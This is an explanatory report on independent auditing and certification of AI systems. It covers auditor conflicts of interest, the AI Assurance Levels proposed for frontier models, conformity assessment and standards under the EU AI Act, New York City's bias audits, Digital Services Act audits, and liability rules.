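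An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found evidence that payment affects what auditors report. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For two years, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

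The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. A measurement at a chimney is also easier to repeat than an audit of a chatbot. But a supervisor could repeat the technical tests from a small sample of AI audits if the auditors keep their test data and logs.

Insurers could also pay for audits. The Schwartz Reisman Institute mentions Munich Re, which insures against certain kinds of AI underperformance and also offers a validation service. An insurer that relies on a lenient audit may have to pay for the resulting losses, so it has a reason to want an accurate one. This incentive applies only to losses that the policy covers. If a hiring program unfairly rejects people who never find out why, there may be no claim.

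### What AI could borrow from financial auditing

Accountants have had the same conflict of interest for much longer. In 2000, the audit firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding debts, and in 2002 the United States tightened its rules for auditors of listed companies. The EU later did the same.

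| Remedy | Accounts of listed companies | AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from consulting | US and EU law bar auditors from many other services for the same client | Accredited certifiers of management systems may not advise on those systems; there is no general rule for other AI auditors |
| Rotation | In the US, the lead partner changes after five years; in the EU, the audit firm usually changes after ten | No general rule |
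| Choice of auditor | In the US, a committee of independent board members, not the managers | Usually the audited company, however it likes |
| Waiting period | A US firm must wait a year if a top manager of the client recently worked on its audit | No general rule |
| Public oversight | In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms and can punish them | Accreditation bodies supervise accredited certifiers; other auditors have no comparable supervisor |

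These rules do not prevent every failure. The audit firm EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before the company collapsed in 2020, when €1.9 billion it had reported turned out not to exist.

Some remedies suit AI better than others. Rotation brings in people with no reason to defend earlier judgements, but a new team needs time to understand a complicated system, and there may be few qualified replacements. Separating auditing from consulting is also hard in a small field, because the people who know how to test a model are often the ones developers ask for advice. TÜV AUSTRIA, for example, offers an AI certificate and partly owns the company that helps clients prepare for it. Public oversight looks most useful at this stage, since a supervisor can inspect a few audit organisations without many more auditors.

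### Levels of assurance for frontier models

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed proposal for auditing the strongest models. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would check what developers claim about safety and security, and compare the developers' systems and practices with laws, company policies and good industry practice. The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

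It would also cover the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it is never sold, for example when the developer uses it internally or fails to protect it from theft.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit can provide:

| Level | What it means | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mainly assess particular systems | Recommended as the starting point for all frontier AI |
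| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

As with limited and reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000, a higher level means that the auditor has checked more, not that the model is safer. A company could get a damning report at AAL-2 and a favorable one at AAL-1, so the label is useful only together with the findings. Auditors at the two levels now within reach cannot rule out serious deception by the developer.

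To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a friendly auditor. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

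A non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of how good the audits are. If the AI companies' contributions were voluntary, the researchers could face the same conflict of interest as the auditors, because a company could stop paying after an unwelcome study. A compulsory fee would avoid that.

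Some contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI, such as METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, so they could benefit from more auditing. But the proposal would expose them to stricter supervision.

### Who wants independent audits?

TÜV-Verband, the association of TÜV companies, has demanded compulsory tests for the most powerful AI models before they go on sale. In September 2026, it said that public authorities or independent testing organisations working on their behalf could carry out the tests. The association and the TÜV AI.Lab then set out a broader plan in a white paper, which *Frontier-KI*, published by manage it, summarised in November. Testers would examine models during development, before release and in use. For AI in factories, transport and energy supply, testing organisations would contribute their industry knowledge. TÜV-Verband's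 *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* also calls for a binding international framework.

The association's members have a business interest in such rules. They plan to sell their joint AI certificates from 2027, and they already inspect many of the factories and vehicles in question. TÜV-Verband's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), describes its work on the AI Act amendments as representing the view of independent assessment bodies. This interest does not make the demand wrong, and the proposal for tests on behalf of a public authority would even weaken the link between auditor and developer if the authority chooses the tester.

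Others who don't run a testing business reach similar conclusions. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing to argue that governments should require AI audits by professional auditors.

Internal auditors have better access to a company's systems than outsiders do, and no secrets leave the company. Self-assessment is also fast, which matters when a company updates a model every few weeks. Its main weakness is that it depends on the company's priorities. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* notes that Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated a division for ethics and society, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety work. A sensible division of labour would have developers do most of the testing and outsiders verify a sample of it, with more outside testing where errors could do serious harm.

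Both positions leave out the people the systems affect. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024) reports on interviews with 34 people in seven countries who work in this field. Ethics audits in companies followed the stages of a financial audit, but they tended to involve stakeholders too little, rarely measured success well and lacked external reporting. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* compared ten governance instruments, including laws, standards and labels, and similarly found that the people most affected had the least say in all but one, a UNESCO method.

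Affected people can point auditors to problems that experts would not think to measure. At the entrance gate, older employees could have complained about waiting for the guard long before anybody calculated a group ratio. Affected people may also disagree with one another, for example about whether a faster gate is worth more errors. One of the practitioners who commented on the requirements of Owotogbe and colleagues stressed that auditors should document what stakeholders said and how they resolved conflicting views. Otherwise, a company could invite people to a meeting and ignore what they said.

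### Why careful developers may go unrewarded

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues for independent certification on economic grounds. It applies the economist George Akerlof's 1970 idea of a "market for lemons", named after an American word for bad used cars. In such a market, buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, so they will not pay extra for the good ones.

Suppose, for example, that half of all tax chatbots are reliable and worth €100 a year to a customer, while the other half are unreliable and worth €50. A reliable chatbot costs its maker €80 a year per customer, and an unreliable one costs €30. Customers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, €75. Makers of reliable chatbots therefore lose at least €5 on each customer and eventually give up, leaving only the unreliable ones.

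With a credible certificate, the careful makers could charge up to €100. The audit would pay for itself if it cost less than €20 per customer. But if lenient auditors also certified the unreliable chatbots, a certified chatbot would again be worth only €75 on average. The economic case for certification therefore depends on auditors being independent.

Investors seem to have the same difficulty as customers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* cites a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital. While 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, only 27% felt their own firm had expertise in them, and 14%, or about eight people, rated their ability to assess the risks as good.

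Publishing more information would not necessarily help. A developer that describes its system's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue it a list of them, while a developer that publishes little avoids this disadvantage. Customers also cannot check whether the information is true.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* responds to the objection that companies lack the measurements that certification would need. It argues that leading developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify. Certificates could also have several tiers, with modest requirements for the lowest. This is convincing for large developers but less so for small ones, which may have few such records. The higher tiers also remain a problem because they would require evidence that a system benefits people, and the paper says that there are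 no mature, widely used measures of benefit.

The other objection is that democratic governments, not private certifiers, should set the rules. The reply is that laws set the minimum, standards turn it into technical requirements, and certifiers check whether companies meet them. Voluntary certification can also start before a law is ready. However, a developer that expects to fail will not apply, so voluntary certificates cannot protect people from the worst systems.

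Another difficulty, according to the paper, is that buyers may care more about price and convenience. It cites SOC 2, a voluntary audit standard for how service companies protect customer data. SOC 2 became practically compulsory without a law because large customers began to demand a report from their suppliers. Similar pressure could work for software that banks and hospitals buy, but individual users of a free chatbot don't have that bargaining power.

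### The Certification Working Group and what followed

The report from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which belongs to the University of Toronto, presents the conclusions of the Certification Working Group. The institute had set up this international group of experts with the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum. It began its research in 2021 and made four recommendations in April 2024:

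- Governments should decide what certification is meant to achieve, and hire people who understand it.
- Governments and other large buyers should create demand, for example by favouring certified systems.
- Everyone involved should complete the basic standards and make clear which documents are suitable for certification.
- Researchers, companies and governments should improve the methods and clarify who is responsible for what.

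The first recommendation addresses the lack of common goals in AI management standards, which better auditors cannot fix. The group found that these standards describe how a company should make decisions, but not whether it should aim for safety, efficiency or profit. As a result, two careful certifiers can approve quite different things. The group thought governments should settle the goals, not standards committees, because only governments have the democratic authority to do so.

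The group also proposed joint certification, which would examine the company and assess the specific product. For AI, neither is enough alone. To clarify responsibilities, the group wanted a shared model of the AI supply chain, like the one NIST published for cloud services in 2011. If a tax chatbot gives wrong advice, the supply chain model would help an auditor decide whether to question the maker of the language model, the company that built the chatbot or the firm that uses it.

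Some of this has since happened. ISO/IEC 42006 filled one of the gaps in the basic standards. AI Assurance, one of the three TÜV certificates that Hesse describes, comes close to joint certification. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* reports that in June 2026 the governor of Connecticut signed a law for a pilot programme in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance goals set by the state. The programme closely follows the group's first recommendation.

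Demand has been slower to develop. In 2026, both Brundage and colleagues and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* were still urging governments to make independent assessment part of public purchasing. A department could start with one contract, for example by requiring bidders for a benefits chatbot to submit a product test by an auditor the department chooses.

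## What does the law require, and which legal foundations are missing?

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to show that each system meets a list of requirements before they sell it. Most providers will assess their own systems. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest, because legislators postponed them when the standards and the national arrangements for assessment were late. Most of the standards are still drafts. The Act also lets providers decide how many errors are acceptable.

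### How the AI Act is meant to work

The Act follows the EU's usual method for product safety, in which the law states what a product must achieve and standards supply the technical details. High-risk uses, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, include exam scoring, credit scoring, CV sorting and robot-assisted surgery. The maker of a hiring program will have to go through these steps:

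1. It checks whether the program counts as high-risk. Programs that sort job applications generally do.
2. It meets the requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system.
3. It follows harmonised standards, or finds its own solution and justifies it.
4. It assesses the program against the requirements. For some other systems, a notified body does this.
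5. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking, which tells buyers that the product meets EU law, and registers the program in an EU database.
6. It monitors the program in use and reports serious incidents. Market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can demand documents, run tests and order a withdrawal.

Following a harmonised standard gives only a presumption of compliance, and only for the requirements the standard covers. If a system follows every standard and still endangers people, the authorities can act against it.

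### Which systems need an outside assessor?

The answer depends more on the legal category than on how much harm a system could do:

| System | Legal category | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Face-verification gate | Not high-risk, because it only confirms a claimed identity | Nobody |
| Emotion recognition in an art installation | High-risk biometric system | A notified body, unless the provider has followed harmonised standards |
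| Hiring program | Other high-risk use | The provider |
| Skin-cancer app | Medical device | Usually a notified body for medical devices |
| Driverless van | Vehicle law | The vehicle approval authority |
| Tax chatbot | Usually not high-risk | Nobody |

The emotion-recognition system in a gallery can therefore need an outside assessor, while a program that decides who gets a job interview does not. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper from Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, argue that relying on self-assessment in this way contradicts basic principles of independent oversight. They call for mandatory third-party audits, repeated audits over a system's life, and a role for the people affected. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could profit from compulsory audits.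 But the hiring program supports their case, because rejected applicants rarely see enough to notice a fault.

The exception for biometric systems depends on standards that mostly do not exist yet. Until harmonised standards cover all the requirements, every provider of an emotion-recognition system will need a notified body. Similarly, product law lets some product makers avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, but they can do so only if standards also cover all the AI requirements. The delay in standards therefore increases demand for notified bodies, which are also delayed.

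General-purpose models are outside this system and need no certification before release. Their providers must document them and publish a summary of the training content, and providers of the riskiest models must also evaluate them and report incidents. Providers can rely on a code of practice that the Commission has judged adequate, but unlike a harmonised standard, such a code gives no presumption of compliance.

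### When the duties begin

The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties, and some websites still give that date. A few days before the deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties by sixteen months for uses such as hiring and by a year for AI in regulated products.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
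| 2 February 2025 | Most of the prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Powers to enforce the rules already in force, and most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

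The amendments also moved machinery out of the main system. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Suppose a company releases a hiring program in November 2027. It can keep selling the same design for years without an assessment, while a competitor that releases its program a month later needs one. This gives companies a reason to release early and to describe later changes as minor.

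Enforcement is also uneven. National authorities received their powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that countries can use these powers only once they have set up the authorities. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, reports that the Commission's list of national contacts, updated on 7 September, still showed no designated authority for several countries.

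### One standard cited, the others in draft

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, are writing the standards at the Commission's request. The first, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

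| Subject | Standard | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Quality and governance of data sets | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
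| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The finished standard, EN 18286, covers how providers organise their work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it applies to all sectors and belongs to a broader set of standards. A hiring company that follows it can presume that its quality management system complies with the Act, but not that its program treats applicants fairly. The drafts on bias, data and accuracy could help with fairness, but they must be ready well before December 2027 for providers to use them.

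### Who should set the numbers?

None of these standards seems to set a numerical limit for a system's errors. EN 18286 deals with the organisation, and a standard that covers both exam scoring and surgical robots could hardly set one error rate for every system. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions. They must also test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but in practice they choose those thresholds themselves.

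This helps because the provider knows the product and can adapt the limit when the technology changes. But the provider also pays for stricter limits, while most of the errors affect other people. A notified body or an authority can object that a limit is too lax, but without a reference value the dispute may be long.

Standards committees are not an obvious alternative. Berendt and colleagues cite the lawyer Martin Ebers, who argues that standards for AI involve legal and ethical decisions that call for democratic debate. An engineer can work out how to measure the gap between two groups' rejection rates, but how large a gap society should tolerate is a political question.

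It would make sense for committees to define the measurement, including the groups, the sample and the uncertainty, and for a public authority to set the limit for each use and give its reasons. Some product law already works this way, such as the American limit for bicycle helmets and the EU's braking requirements for driverless vehicles.

A limit set too early could be arbitrary, because for many uses nobody knows what good systems can achieve. Until the authorities know more, they could require providers to publish their own limits and the reasons for them. After a few years, the authorities could see from these which limits careful providers can meet.

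If standards are missing or inadequate, the Act also lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" without the committees. These are technical rules with the same legal effect as a harmonised standard. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, asked the Commission whether it would consider using common specifications to replace deficient AI standards.

### The dispute over how the standards are made

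The question was part of an inquiry that began in July 2025 with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the AI committee. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients. EU courts regard harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the group thought the public should be able to see who writes them.

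In its reply, the European Commission described how it supervises the work. It had registered seven officials as observers on the committee, and about a dozen people reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on matters such as the participation of small companies and civil society. The Commission also assesses each finished standard before citing it, but it is not allowed to interfere in the technical content. When the campaign group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it held no documents showing them, which makes it hard to judge whether the committee is balanced.

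The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and its review of the finished standards was meaningful. But she made several non-binding suggestions for getting the standards bodies to work more openly, announced on 27 November in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

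Berendt and colleagues are more critical. They write that civil society organisations and academics often have only observer status, that companies with large budgets do most of the work, and that neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. The Commission points out that both can formally object after it has cited a standard. But the Commission itself then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard.

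The Act does provide for an advisory forum in which commercial and non-commercial members have equal weight. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026. By then the committee had already drafted most of the standards, so the forum can have had little influence on them. The rules for standard-setting may also change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation in autumn 2026.

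### How many notified bodies are there?

Authorities seem to have designated few organisations, if any, to assess AI systems under the AI Act so far. They could hardly have designated many before 27 July 2026, because the official list of codes that defines what each body may assess took effect only then. The European Union created eleven codes for regulated products, three for biometric systems and eight for types of technology. A body that wants to assess emotion recognition from video, for example, would need both the code for emotion recognition and the one for images and video. AI agents share a code with other "emerging AI technologies", so the code alone will not show whether a body knows how to test an agent.

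To speed things up, legislators temporarily let notified bodies that already assess medical devices, lifts or toys also assess the AI in these products, provided that the authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, this power lasts only 18 months, so it ends about six months before the duties for products begin. It will help makers who want an early assessment, but bodies that are fully designated by then will do most of the work.

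Public authorities, rather than notified bodies, will handle some assessments. When a biometric system intended for police or immigration authorities needs an outside assessment, a market surveillance authority does it. The Commission is responsible for pre-market assessments of the systems that its AI Office supervises, including many that companies build on their own general-purpose models. This avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a client pays the assessor, but the assessing authorities will need their own technical staff.

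### New York City required audits before agreeing on what they should show

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, was one of the first laws to require audits of AI. An employer that uses an automated tool to select applicants or decide on promotions must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance.

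The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. Suppose a program selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women for an interview. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio for women is 15 / 20 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies have used since 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the program, although it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

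In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool largely determines the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. The researchers called the result "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law or is exempt.

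In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city department in charge had received only two complaints in two years, and the city's hotline had misdirected three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about such tools. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

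A pass mark alone would not have fixed this, because most employers published nothing to compare with it. The city would also have needed a list of the tools in use and staff who could recognise a violation. The EU meets part of this need by listing high-risk uses in the law and requiring registration in a database. But a provider can decide that its system is exempt, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this decision and register the system, so authorities can still find it. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The 2026 amendments reduced the information that providers must register for systems they consider exempt.

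### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover duties such as assessing the risks that a platform's recommendation algorithms pose to society. The first reports appeared in late 2024, and large accounting firms wrote many of them.

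The law is stricter than the AI Act in several respects. Platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises. An auditor may not have provided other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and may not charge a fee that depends on the result. If the auditor finds faults, the platform has a month to explain what it will do about them.

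The audit criteria were weaker than the rules on auditor independence. The law requires platforms to assess risks "diligently" and to take "reasonable" measures against them, but no standard explains what these terms mean for a recommendation algorithm. Platforms have to show auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, and auditors could end up judging the platforms by those same benchmarks. Some auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their reports left some of the most disputed questions unanswered.

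Since the 2026 amendments, if an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, the authorities are to look first at the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. A chatbot built into such a search engine could therefore be audited under that act before anyone examines it under the AI Act.

### What auditors are entitled to see

Auditors' rights of access depend on which law they work under:

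| Who examines the system | What they can demand |
|---|---|
| Notified body | Documents and data sets; the model itself if other means are not enough |
| Market surveillance authority | Documents and data sets; source code under certain conditions |
| Auditor under the Digital Services Act | All relevant data and premises of the platform |
| Bias auditor in New York City | Whatever the employer and the tool's maker provide |
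| Voluntary certifier | Whatever the contract allows |
| Journalist or independent researcher | Mostly what any customer can see |

A notified body has the strongest powers before a product goes on sale. If the provider's tests do not convince it, it can run its own. It can also ask for the trained model and its parameters, but only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors cannot find some faults without access to a model's internals, so they would probably want this access to come earlier.

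Many providers build on a model from another company and cannot open it to an auditor. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, and authorities can now fine companies that break this duty. The Act also leaves a gap when a customer turns an ordinary product into a high-risk one. The original provider normally has to help with the new assessment, but it can avoid this by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

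The amendments also require public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, to go through the market surveillance authority when they use the AI Act to obtain documents. The authority can get the documents from the provider. In countries that have not yet set up an authority, these bodies cannot make such requests, but they keep any powers they have under other laws.

The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, but the AI Act gives independent researchers no similar right to examine a hiring program. They will have to work with what they can observe from outside, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

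### When an auditor makes a mistake

If a notified body approves a faulty medical app, an injured patient may want compensation from the notified body as well as the maker. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. But the Act does not specify when these bodies are liable to the people harmed.

Courts have already faced this question in the PIP breast implant scandal. In a 2017 case about TÜV Rheinland, the manufacturer's notified body, the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies have no general duty to inspect products or make unannounced visits, but must take the necessary steps if they have evidence that a product may not comply. Whether patients can claim damages depends on national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2020 that a notified body could in principle be liable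 to them. The same mistake by an AI auditor could therefore lead to damages in one country but not in another.

Courts usually ask whether the auditor worked as carefully as a competent colleague would have, but AI auditing has little settled practice to compare with. It is unclear, for example, whether a careful auditor should have searched for backdoors or tested the app on more than 20 melanomas on dark skin. An audit standard would help both sides, because patients could point to a step the auditor skipped, and auditors could show that they had done what was expected.

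Too much liability would also cause problems. If one missed fault could bankrupt a small certifier, only large companies would offer certificates, and they might refuse the difficult cases where an outside check is most useful. Legislators could cap liability for honest mistakes and leave it unlimited for gross negligence.

### What a certificate is worth in court

A certificate does not protect a maker from liability under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker must pay for injuries that its defective product causes, even if the maker was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

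Suppose the skin-cancer app has a valid certificate and misses a patient's melanoma. The maker can use the certificate as evidence that the app was reasonably safe, but the court can still find the app defective. The maker escapes liability if the defect results from obeying a legal requirement, but this defence does not cover following a voluntary standard.

Breaking the rules has a much clearer effect. If the patient shows that the app violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes that the app is defective, and the maker has to prove otherwise. For now, the patient would have to rely on the medical device rules, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to such products until August 2028.

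Courts can also order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. An audit report that lists known weaknesses could therefore reach the patient's lawyer, which might discourage some companies from commissioning thorough audits. However, a maker is liable even for defects it did not know about, so avoiding an audit does little to protect it from paying damages.

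The directive applies to makers, importers and some sellers, but not to certifiers, who are liable only under national law. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not for discrimination or lost income alone. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring program has to use anti-discrimination law, and can also complain to the market surveillance authority. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made some claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

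### Recognition across borders and US proposals

A notified body's certificate is valid throughout the EU. It lasts up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for other high-risk systems. The AI Act also lets bodies outside the EU do the assessments if the EU has an agreement with their country, but no such agreement for AI seems to exist yet. A Canadian or Japanese maker of an emotion-recognition system will therefore need an assessor designated in the EU.

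International standards solve only part of this problem. A company can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in many countries, but that standard gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Countries may also want different limits. The European draft standard for bicycle helmets sets a stricter limit than the American one, so a helmet that passes in the United States can fail in Europe even if both sides trust the laboratory. Countries could still accept each other's measurements and apply their own limits, but for AI they would first have to agree on how to measure.

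In the United States, legislators disagree about whether outside checks should be compulsory. A Senate bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before release. Another, the VET AI Act, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for internal and external audits. Either bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of frontier models to publish the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. Connecticut's pilot programme for independent assessments is closer to certification.
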